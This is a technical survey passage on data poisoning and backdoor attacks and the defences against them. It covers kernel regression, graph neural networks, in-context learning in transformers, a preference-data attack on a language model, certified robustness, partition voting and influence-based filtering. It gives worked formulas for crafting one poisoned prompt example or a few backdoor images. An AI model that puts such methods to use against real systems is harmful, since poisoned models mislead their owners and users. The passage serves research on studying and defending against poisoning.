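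Guessed labels can spread like this without any change in the kernel. In the example on the line, kernel ridge regression with the fixed kernel exp(−d²) and λ = 0.2 predicts 0.09 at the target. It predicts negative values at the two added points, so a method that trains on its own guesses would label both −1. After refitting with those labels, it predicts −0.18 at the target. The success of Carlini's attack is therefore not evidence that the network's kernel changed, although the kernel may have changed.

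Other attacks on graph-based learning use false labels. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) tested one in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, using two classes of MNIST with 50,000 training images, only 50 of them labelled. Flipping two of the 50 labels raised the error rate to about 50%, no better than guessing. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020) also uses false labels. Flipping a label doesn't change the graph, so the damage comes from the direct effect. The unlabelled images still matter because they determine how far each false label spreads. In the MNIST test, there was one label for every thousand images on average.

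### Altered neighbours in a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. It combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so an unlabelled node can affect the similarity between two labelled ones. Suppose the labelled nodes a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) both have the unlabelled node u = (0.71, 0.71) as their only neighbour. If the network replaces each node with the average of itself and its neighbours, the similarity between a and b is 0.60. If an attacker changes u to (−0.71, −0.71), the similarity falls to −0.10, although a, b and their labels are unchanged.

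Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) study this attack in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. They let the attacker change the features of some unlabelled nodes by a limited amount and calculate how many correct predictions are provably safe. An ordinary network that ignores the links never uses unlabelled nodes in training, so the attack cannot affect it. Graph networks are exposed only through the links, because the training method does not guess any labels.

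Yet this exposure did not make the graph networks worse overall. One test used the two largest classes of Cora-ML, a citation graph, and let the attacker control a tenth of the 1,215 unlabelled nodes. When the attacker could make only small changes, nearly all the graph networks had more correct predictions that were provably safe than the ordinary network had correct predictions, safe or not, because the links improved accuracy by more than the attacker could reduce it.

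In synthetic graphs, adding links increased the number of provably safe predictions when the attacker's changes were small and reduced it when they were large. This may be because each link adds a neighbour to the average, which dilutes small changes but also gives the attacker another path. Some of the altered nodes were themselves test inputs, so these figures don't measure the kernel effect alone.

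### One altered example in a prompt

A transformer can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The prompt is then the training set, so an attacker who can edit it can poison the model. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) analyses this attack for linear regression. The prompt contains M examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x, and the transformer has to predict the label of x.

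The simplest case is a single attention layer without the softmax. The model represents each example as a column containing xᵢ and yᵢ, and the new input as a column containing x and 0. Attention multiplies every column by a score that compares it with the new input's column, adds up the results and divides by M. In general, both inputs and labels could enter the scores and the output. Anwar and colleagues use an earlier result that pretraining on random regression tasks, from a suitable starting point, keeps most of these parameters at zero. Only the inputs then enter the scores, and only the labels enter the output:

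f(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀWx

The matrix W comes from pretraining and does not depend on the prompt. The model therefore weights labels by a fixed similarity, xᵢᵀWx, and an attacker who edits the prompt can use only the direct effect. When W is the identity matrix, ridge regression with plain inner products and very large λ gives the same weights apart from scale, because A is close to I/λ when λ is very large.

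Each example contributes a separate term to the sum, so altering one can produce any prediction b. Let S be the sum of yᵢxᵢᵀWx over the other examples. The attacker needs the altered example (x′, y′) to satisfy

y′ · x′ᵀWx = Mb − S

If the attacker can change only the label, dividing by x′ᵀWx gives the required y′. If the attacker can change only the input, one solution is to point x′ along Wx:

x′ = Wx · (Mb − S)/(y′‖Wx‖²)

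For the earlier three-example dataset, with labels 2, 1 and 3, W = I and x = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the prediction is 1.36. An attacker can change it to −5 by setting the label of x₂ to −38.75, or by keeping the label at 1 and moving x₂ to (−11.2, 0, −14.9). Anwar and colleagues prove that such an attack exists at every stage of pretraining and for any example in the prompt, except in cases with probability zero.

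They describe the necessary changes as very minimal, which is true of the number of examples changed but not always of the size of the change. In their setting, inputs have 20 random coordinates and a prompt contains 40 examples. With W = I, an attacker who changes a label must make it about nine times its usual size to move the prediction by a typical amount. An attacker who changes the input instead needs a vector only about twice the usual length, because the attacker can also choose its direction.

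The same difference appeared in attacks on transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, which uses softmax attention and several layers. In eight-layer models, altering one input usually brought the prediction close to the attacker's target, but attacks on labels generally had to alter several labels. GPT-2 differs from the one-layer model in more than its softmax, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of softmax.

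Adding layers did not consistently make the models harder to attack. Longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a fixed proportion, which fits the factor M in the formulas. Adversarial training helped more. Models trained on prompts with three altered examples also became much more resistant to attacks that altered seven. Adversarial fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining worked about as well as adversarial training from the start.

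Anwar and colleagues also tested whether attacks on two simpler methods carry over to GPT-2-style models. The methods were the one-layer formula, which amounts to a single step of gradient descent, and ordinary least squares. With plain inner products, these correspond to ridge regression with very large λ and with λ close to zero. Attacks calculated for the one-layer formula increased the GPT-2-style models' errors but did not move their predictions to the target. Attacks on least squares carried over only to some models. Attacks also transferred poorly between larger models that differed only in their random seed.

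The GPT-2-style models therefore seem to follow neither of the simple rules, but this does not show that the prompt changes the similarities they compute between inputs. A second layer would make this possible. If the first layer added a multiple of Cxᵢ to each input xᵢ, where C is the sum of xxᵀ over the prompt, altering one example could change the similarities among all the others, as in the linearised attention analysed earlier.

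### Backdoors designed with a frozen NTK

In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) designed poisoned images using the NTK of a network trained on clean data. They froze this NTK and optimised a few images so that kernel regression with it would learn a backdoor, then added the images to the training set of a real network. The attack thus assumes that the poison does not change the kernel.

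Their formula for adding one example is the earlier one with λ = 0, and it explains why a faint trigger can be more effective in training than a strong one. Suppose a poisoned image matches a clean training image except for a trigger of strength ε, in a feature direction that no clean image uses. The poisoned image's label then has weight 1/ε in the prediction for a test image with a trigger of strength 1, through the same extrapolation that gave a label a weight of 5 in an earlier example. With a ridge penalty, the weight is ε/(ε² + λ), which rises as the trigger gets fainter but falls once ε is below √λ. Hayase and Oh found that their optimisation generally made the trigger fainter, especially when it could use only a few images.

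They tested the attack on a network that distinguished trucks from deer in CIFAR-10, with faint stripes as the trigger. The table gives the percentage of test images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class. Without poison, the figure was 5.5%.

| Poisoned images | Optimised images, frozen NTK | Optimised images, real network | Ordinary images plus trigger, real network |
|---|---|---|---|
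| 1 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 72.1 | 21.3 |
| 30 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 49.6 |

Optimised images worked much better than ordinary ones, which needed about 300 copies of the trigger to reach 89.3%. But the frozen NTK greatly overestimated the effect of a single image. The real network's kernel may have changed in response to the poison, or the optimisation may have exploited details of the frozen kernel that another training run does not reproduce, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

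The attack's success depended heavily on which kernel Hayase and Oh used to design the poisoned images. With ten poisoned images, the attack succeeded 72.1% of the time using the trained NTK, 23.1% using the infinite-width NTK and 11.3% using the NTK from before training. Each attack worked on the kernel it was designed for. What a network learns from clean data therefore affects how to poison it, even if the poison doesn't change the kernel.

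Hayase and Oh also attacked Laplace kernel regression, in which similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Ten poisoned images succeeded only 11% of the time, even on the training images, compared with 100% for a single image under the NTK. They attribute the difference to the NTK giving distant training examples more influence.

### Certificates for false labels

An attack gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, whereas a certificate gives a guarantee. Certifying a neural network is difficult because every possible poisoned dataset leads to a different trained network. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by analysing infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime. The NTK of such a network depends on the inputs, and on the graph if there is one, but not on the labels, so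 the same Gram matrix applies to every possible relabelling of the training set.

For kernel ridge regression this makes the problem easy, because f(x) is a weighted sum of labels and the weights stay the same when labels are flipped. Suppose the three examples used earlier all have the label +1. Their label weights at x are 0.42, 0.12 and 0.67, so the prediction is 1.21. Flipping a label subtracts twice its weight. Flipping the label of x₃ gives −0.13, so a single false label can change the prediction's sign. If x₃ comes from a trusted source, flipping both of the other labels still leaves the prediction positive, at 0.13. In general, the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that support the prediction most, and counting the flips needed to change its sign gives an exact certificate.

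Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, use this method for regression and extend it to support vector machines. These also predict with a weighted sum of similarities, Σᵢ ỹᵢαᵢk(xᵢ, x), where ỹᵢ is the possibly false label and αᵢ lies between 0 and a limit C. The αᵢ normally depend on all the labels, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that if C times the largest row sum of |K| is at most 1, every αᵢ equals C whatever the labels. No training example can then exceed the margin that the loss requires, so training pushes every αᵢ to its limit.

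The largest row sum in the three-example matrix is 1.8, so any C up to 0.55 meets the condition. The prediction is then proportional to 0.6 + 0.48 + 0.8 = 1.88. Flipping the label of x₃ reduces this sum to 0.28, which is still positive, so this model provably tolerates one false label, while ridge regression with λ = 0.2 tolerates none. The one-layer attention model has the same form, but a single label could control its prediction because the regression labels in the prompt were unbounded. Here, a flipped label can change only from +1 to −1.

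On CIFAR-10, the method certified some test predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set. The infinitely wide network received features from SimCLR, which learns from images without their labels, so flipped labels cannot change the features. Altered images could change them, and the certificate does not cover an attacker who changes the kernel this way.

### Exact certificates for graph networks

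Sabanayagam and colleagues do not restrict C, so in their setting a label change also alters the αᵢ. They write the whole problem, including the conditions that a trained support vector machine must satisfy, as a mixed-integer linear program, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Products such as αᵢỹᵢ are not linear, but because ỹᵢ can only be +1 or −1 and αᵢ has known limits, a few linear inequalities can force a new variable to equal the product. The solution is therefore exact, but computing time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, which limits the method to a few hundred.

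This suits graphs, which often have few labelled nodes. The next results are for two graphs with 20 labelled nodes each, the two-class version of Cora-ML and a synthetic graph. The figures are the percentage of test predictions that are certain not to change when the attacker chooses one set of flips for the whole test set. The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages features over neighbours, and SGC is a simplified version without ReLU units.

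| Network | Cora-ML, 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | Synthetic, 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 85.7 | 67.0 | 48.0 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary network | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 76.1 | 50.7 | 43.8 |

The ordinary network was the least robust in every column. Some differences between graph networks on Cora-ML are smaller than the variation between runs, and the networks' ranking changed from one dataset to another. Adding layers either made little difference or reduced robustness in networks with skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers. None of these networks uses attention to combine neighbours, so this comparison under equal poisoning budgets does not show how attention would perform.

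More links overall, and more links within the same class, generally improved robustness to small and moderate numbers of flipped labels but reduced it for large numbers. The reason may be the same as in the earlier example of duplicates. Averaging over neighbours makes nodes in the same class more alike, so they share leverage and one false label has less effect. But once most of the labels in a group of similar nodes are false, the predictions for the whole group change together.

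Guarantees are harder to obtain when the attacker alters features, as in the experiments by Gosch and colleagues. The kernel values are then unknown too, so the program contains products of two continuous variables, αⱼ and Kᵢⱼ. Gosch and colleagues replace each kernel value with a range that contains every value the attacker could produce. Any certificate this yields is valid, but some robust predictions may not get one, because the program can combine kernel values that no single attack could produce together. The gap between the certificates and actual attacks was small for small changes and wider for large ones.

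### Why the guarantee fails for a kernel that learns from labels

The exact certificates hold for infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its output differs from the kernel predictor's by an amount of order ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. A certified prediction far from the class boundary is therefore likely to remain safe in a very wide network. But infinite width alone is not enough for the certificates to hold. As explained earlier, infinitely wide networks can learn features if their outputs are scaled differently, and their kernels then depend on the labels.

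Applying the certificate to such a kernel as if it were fixed can give a false guarantee. In the earlier example, a network with complete freedom to learn its kernel learns K = yyᵀ. If that kernel stays frozen, flipping one of the four labels never changes a predicted class, so the method would certify every prediction against one false label. But if the network relearns its kernel with the flipped label, the prediction at the mislabelled input changes sign.

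A valid certificate would need a limit on how much any permitted relabelling could change the kernel. The program would then contain products of unknown coefficients and unknown kernel values, as it does when features are altered. Replacing the kernel values with ranges would make the certificate incomplete.

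## Which defences reduce the sensitivity, and what do they cost?

A defence can limit an example's direct effect, its kernel effect or both. Most defences limit what a model can learn from a few examples, so they also make it harder to learn from valid but rare ones.

### A larger ridge parameter

Raising λ lowers the leverage of every example. To see how well this works against a backdoor, suppose c clean examples have the feature vector a and the label +1. The attacker adds m examples with the feature vector a + t, where t is the trigger, and the label −1. If a and t have length 1 and are at right angles, ridge regression with plain inner products gives a clean input with the trigger added the prediction

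f(a + t) = (cλ − m(c + 2λ))/(cm + cλ + 2mλ + λ²)

The backdoor works when this is negative, which requires m > cλ/(c + 2λ). With c = 1,000:

| λ | Poisoned examples needed | Prediction at a without poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 84 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 0.500 |

When λ is much smaller than c, the attacker needs about λ poisoned examples. Even when λ is very large, about half as many poisoned examples as clean ones are enough.

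The shrinkage in the last column does little harm to a classifier because it uses only the sign. The main drawback is that the formula is the same for a trigger and a genuine feature. If t distinguished a rare bird from a common one, a model with λ = 100 would need 84 correctly labelled photographs of the rare bird to recognise it.

A loss with a limited slope protects against extreme labels but, as shown earlier, not against plausible false ones. It therefore adds little in classification, where a false label can only be another class. In a support vector machine, the limit C on each coefficient works similarly to λ. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates require a small C, which may reduce accuracy.

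### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds noise to training so that no single example can greatly change the probability of any outcome. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example, and let E be any set of possible trained models. A training method is ε-differentially private if

P(E | D) ≤ e^ε · P(E | D′)

Goldblum and colleagues point out that this framework, which researchers developed to protect privacy, also limits how much a few poisoned examples can change a model.

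The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. Each poisoned example added to a clean training set can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so m of them can multiply it by at most e^(mε). If ε = 0.1 and the attacker's goal would occur with probability 0.01 without any poison, the upper limit on that probability is 0.011 with one poisoned example, 0.027 with ten and 0.20 with thirty. With 47 or more, the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A common variant adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. For m examples, this constant grows to δ(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 180δ for thirty examples at the same ε.

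The guarantee covers the kernel effect only if every step that uses the data is private. If an engineer learns features from poisoned data without privacy and then trains only the last layer privately, the guarantee does not cover changes in the features.

By definition, differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from rare examples. The memorisation score defined earlier can be at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.095 for ε = 0.1, so a model this private can hardly learn a label that only one example supports. Goldblum and colleagues also warn that when many users send data or model updates to a central server, the noise added for privacy can hide malicious contributions.

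### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed function of each example determines its part, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote. If 31 of 50 classifiers vote for one class and 18 for the runner-up, six insertions or deletions can at worst narrow the vote to 25 to 24, so the prediction stays the same. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

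This defence limits both routes because each classifier learns its own kernel from its own part. The limit holds only if no step uses the whole training set. The code Levine and Feizi built on scaled the images using constants computed from all the training data, so they changed it to compute the constants separately for each part.

Voting lowers accuracy because each classifier trains on less data. In the table, the median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still certified and correctly classified.

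| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |

With k parts, a certificate cannot exceed k/2, so large certificates require many parts. On CIFAR-10, however, the accuracy lost by using many parts outweighs the benefit. Accuracy falls most on rare cases, because a type of case with only one training example can influence only one vote.

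*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses* notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger alone does not fool a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs n examples for a task, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If so, voting with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

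### When one model is more robust than a vote

The standard certificate is often too pessimistic because it is calculated as if one poisoned example could always change a classifier's vote. Suppose 100 identical training examples have correct labels, and ties favour the correct class. An attacker must flip 51 labels to change a single model's prediction. If ten voting classifiers each train on ten of the examples, the attacker must flip six labels in each of six classifiers' training sets, or 36 in total. Voting makes this prediction easier to attack because the attacker can ignore the other four classifiers. The prediction still withstands any 35 flips, but the standard certificate guarantees only that it withstands five.

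Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each classifier can withstand and combine the results. With kernel regression and λ = 100, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 219 flips for 10 parts and 173 for 1,000. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, it was 356 for 12 parts and 82 for 1,200. With very small λ, however, more parts gave better certificates.

On MNIST 1s and 7s, a single kernel regression model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at the number of label flips where the best voting ensemble's had fallen to zero. So if a model already spreads its reliance over many labels, dividing the data can make it less robust. These results cover only label flips under a fixed kernel.

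Dividing the training data lowers accuracy especially sharply on graphs with few labels. On the citation graph Cora-ML, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that dividing the labels into 100 parts reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%. Training the classifiers on guessed labels restored it to between 70% and 80% in most cases. When the attacker could alter both labels and links, the method could use only about ten parts and certified hardly any predictions against even one change.

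Voting can also help when the certificate guarantees nothing. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests an attack on preference data, the comparisons that teach a language model which answers people prefer. The attack manipulated 10% of the data to make the model bring up a chosen subject. In the less random of two sampling settings, it succeeded 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the subject, against a single billion-parameter model, but at most 1.6% of the time against 20 models voting on each token.

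With that much poison, probably every part contained some, so the certificate cannot explain the improvement. The improvement may have come from each model seeing only about a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which would matter if the attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. The defence requires running 20 models to generate each token.

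### Keeping untrusted data out of the kernel

If the kernel comes from trusted data, an untrusted example has only its direct effect. Levine and Feizi tested a version of this defence for attackers who can change labels but not images. They learned features from all the images without labels and divided only the labels among the classifiers. The next table compares their method with ordinary partition voting on CIFAR-10.

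| Method | Parts | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels divided | 50 | 70.2 | 9 insertions or deletions |
| Only labels divided | 50 | 90.9 | 25 label flips |
| Images and labels divided | 1,000 | 44.5 | None |
| Only labels divided | 1,000 | 89.0 | 392 label flips |

Sharing the features recovers most of the accuracy lost to voting. The certificates are not directly comparable, though, because they cover different attacks. If an attacker can alter images, the guarantee no longer holds, because one altered image could change the features that every classifier uses.

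Learning the features from a separate, trusted dataset would stop poisoned examples from changing the kernel, but they could still change the model fitted with it. Koh and Liang's attack on the dog and fish classifier worked even though the features were frozen.

Suppose we fix the kernel in linearised attention by computing C from trusted data that contain c₀ copies of some input, and then train on c labelled copies from an untrusted source. The prediction is cc₀²/(cc₀² + λ), compared with c³/(c³ + λ) when the same c copies determine both the kernel and the fit. At equal shrinkage, adding a labelled untrusted copy changes the prediction a third as much, and adding an unlabelled one doesn't change it. But if the trusted data contain nothing similar to that input, c₀ = 0 and the prediction stays at zero, however many labelled copies the untrusted source supplies.

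### Dropping weak directions and limiting outliers

Minoza and colleagues attribute attention's sensitivity to its high condition number, so one possible defence is to drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. In the three-example dataset with plain inner products and λ = 0.2, dropping the weak direction lowers the leverage of x₁ from 0.70 to 0.45. But the model can then no longer distinguish x₁ from x₂, so it predicts 1.35 for both, although their labels are 2 and 1. Under linearised attention, λ = 0.2 already removes 96% of the weak direction, so dropping it would change little.

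A sharp cut-off can also make a model more sensitive to a single example. Suppose we drop every direction with an eigenvalue below 5 and use λ = 0.2 for the rest. Four identical examples labelled +1, whose kernel value with every other input is zero, give a prediction of zero at their position because the cut-off drops their direction. A fifth copy raises the eigenvalue to 5, so the direction is kept and the prediction jumps to 0.96. Under ridge regression with λ = 5 and no cut-off, the fifth copy raises the prediction only from 0.44 to 0.50.

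Another option is to make the kernel less sensitive to outliers. In linearised attention, C is proportional to the covariance matrix of the inputs, computed without subtracting their mean. If 100 inputs of length 1 lie in the same direction, adding one input of length 10 in that direction doubles C along it and quadruples the similarities that depend on it. Capping every input's length at 1 reduces the increase in those similarities to about 2%.

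More refined methods estimate a covariance matrix reliably even when a fraction of the data is corrupt. Levine and Feizi cite two from 2016, by Diakonikolas and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues, and point out that such guarantees do not apply to individual predictions. A robust estimate may also treat valid but unusual inputs as outliers. The argument here for robust estimates and for dropping weak directions is based only on the formulas, not on tests of either as a defence for data-dependent kernels.

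### Penalising steep slopes

Granziol proposes adding a penalty of (η/2)‖∇L‖² to the training loss, where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the input. A model with shallow slopes cannot change its answer abruptly when a small trigger appears. For kernel ridge regression, Granziol gives the equations

(K + λI + ηB)α = y,  df(η) = tr[K(K + λI + ηB)⁻¹]

Here B is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, computed from the kernel's slopes at the training inputs. The effective degrees of freedom, df, measure how much of the variation in the labels the model can fit. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so without the penalty, df is the sum of the leverages.

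Let N be the inverse matrix in the formula for df. The derivative of df with respect to η is −tr(KNBN), which cannot be positive. By Granziol's theorem, df falls and the training error rises as η grows, so the model fits all labels less closely, including false ones. For plain inner products, the penalty is equivalent to a larger λ. In the three-example dataset, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers df from 2.23 to 1.87.

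Granziol's derivation has some gaps. Minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the slope of f gives K⁻¹B where Granziol has B, although df still falls. The analysis covers the slope of f, but the experiments penalise the slope of the loss. For squared loss, the slope of the loss is (f(x) − y)∇f, which is zero for any example the model fits exactly, however steep f is there.

Granziol also argues that for the squared-exponential kernel, the penalty acts like a larger bandwidth. A larger bandwidth makes all inputs more similar, including the poison and its target, which contradicts Granziol's claim that it makes it harder for poison to count as close to its target. It can still help, because clean examples then have more influence on inputs with the trigger. For example, suppose 100 clean examples at one position are labelled +1, five poisoned examples at a distance of 1 are labelled −1,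 and λ = 1. Under the kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), raising ℓ from 1 to 3 changes the prediction at the poisoned position from −0.62 to 0.23. The backdoor fails, but the model would also misclassify five valid examples of a rare type at that position.

### How well the slope penalty worked

Granziol tested the penalty in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments mentioned earlier, with a small L-shaped mark as the trigger. On both datasets, a stronger penalty lowered the attack's success rate but always lowered clean accuracy too. Data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images) was not an effective defence on its own, but combining it with the penalty forced the attacker to poison a much larger share of the data.

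Granziol presents most of these results as curves. The exact figures below come from a table with no dataset label. The poison fraction was 0.02, and all the runs used augmentation.

| Penalty strength η | Accuracy, 90 epochs (%) | Attack success, 90 epochs (%) | Accuracy, 450 epochs (%) | Attack success, 450 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| 30,000 | 79.2 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
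| 100,000 | 75.2 | 6.6 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the attack, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training for 450 epochs recovered 3.9 points but raised the attack's success from 6.6% to 70.7%. One possible reason is that longer training fits the poisoned labels more closely, which reduces the slope of the loss and so weakens the penalty.

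The table only partly supports Granziol's conclusion that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety. At an attack success rate of about 82%, longer training raises accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%. At about 71%, accuracy is 79% either way, and none of the longer runs comes close to the low success rate of 6.6%. The figures also don't support Granziol's description of the resulting networks as immune to data poisoning.

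### Filtering by influence

A defender can also try to find and remove the harmful examples, rather than restrict what every example can do. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with one test input that the attack has affected. It computes the influence of every training example on that input, then gives the input a random label, alters the image (for instance by blurring or rotating it), and computes the influences again. The influence of poisoned examples usually drops sharply. The method flags examples whose influence drops after nearly every alteration, and the defender retrains without them.

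The method was tested against three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each of which has 50,000 training images. The patch attack adds a mark to the corner of an image, and the frequency attack adds a faint pattern to the whole image. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack on one target. The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of poisoned images.

| Attack | Poison found (%) | Flagged images that were poisoned (%) | Clean images removed (approx.) |
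|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency | 100 | 13.3 | 3,300 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 19.4 | 3.3 | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.1 | 17.6 | 2,300 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency | 100 | 2.9 | 4,200 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 62.4 | 2.1 | 3,600 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 96.9 | 37.3 | 600 |

After retraining, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The best competing methods achieved this in only three of the six cases. The filter found only a fifth of the poison in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, but removing that fifth ended the attack. Removing the other four-fifths instead left the attack fully effective.

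Most of the removed images were clean. In the same test, accuracy was 91.0% after removing the flagged images and 92.2% after removing only the poisoned images that the filter had missed. The loss of accuracy can be larger. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, simply removing the images with the highest influence also eliminated a patch backdoor, but left accuracy at 68.7%, compared with 79.7% for Δ-Influence.

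Filtering by leverage has the same problem. In the wrong-label test by Li, Li and Chen described earlier, the top 20% of images by self-influence contained 94% of the wrong labels. Deleting that 20% would also have removed about 5,300 of the 45,000 correctly labelled images.

*HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) keeps influential examples instead of deleting them. It selects the training images with the largest influence on a validation set, whether helpful or harmful, and changes their pixels slightly in the direction that should lower the validation loss. This preserves some of the information in valid examples, but the direction depends on the validation set. If a rare type of image is missing from that set, the set provides no direct evidence that training examples of that type are useful.

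### Why filters remove rare examples

Average accuracy can hide the harm to rare cases. Feldman and Zhang found in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) that networks memorise some correctly labelled examples that significantly improve accuracy on test images that look similar to them but are unusual for their class. Most of these examples help with only one test image, so deleting one barely changes average accuracy but may remove the model's only support for that case. According to Feldman and Zhang, how much accuracy a model loses by not memorising examples depends on how many are available and how varied the data are.

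A small example shows why a filter may be unable to tell correctly labelled rare examples from mislabelled ones. Suppose 100 training inputs are at (1, 0, 0) and correctly labelled +1. Two more are labelled −1. The one at (0.8, 0.6, 0) is an unusual, mislabelled member of the common class, and the one at (0.8, 0, 0.6) is a correctly labelled member of a rare class. Ridge regression with plain inner products and λ = 0.1 gives the following results.

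| | Common example | Wrong label | Valid rare example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Label in the training set | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leverage | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Leave-one-out error | 0.007 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Prediction, all examples kept | 0.99 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Prediction, both unusual examples removed | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Any threshold on leverage or the size of the leave-one-out error either keeps both unusual examples or removes both. Removing them corrects the prediction for the unusual member of the common class but makes the prediction for the rare class wrong. No other score computed from the training set alone can separate the two, because they have the same relationship to the rest of the data. Separating them requires outside information, such as a trusted test image of the rare class.

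A second example of the rare class would also help, because each would help the model predict the other. The leave-one-out error would shrink from −1.80 to −0.39 for each example, so a threshold of 1 would keep both. But an attacker can protect a false label the same way, by adding a second copy of the mislabelled example.
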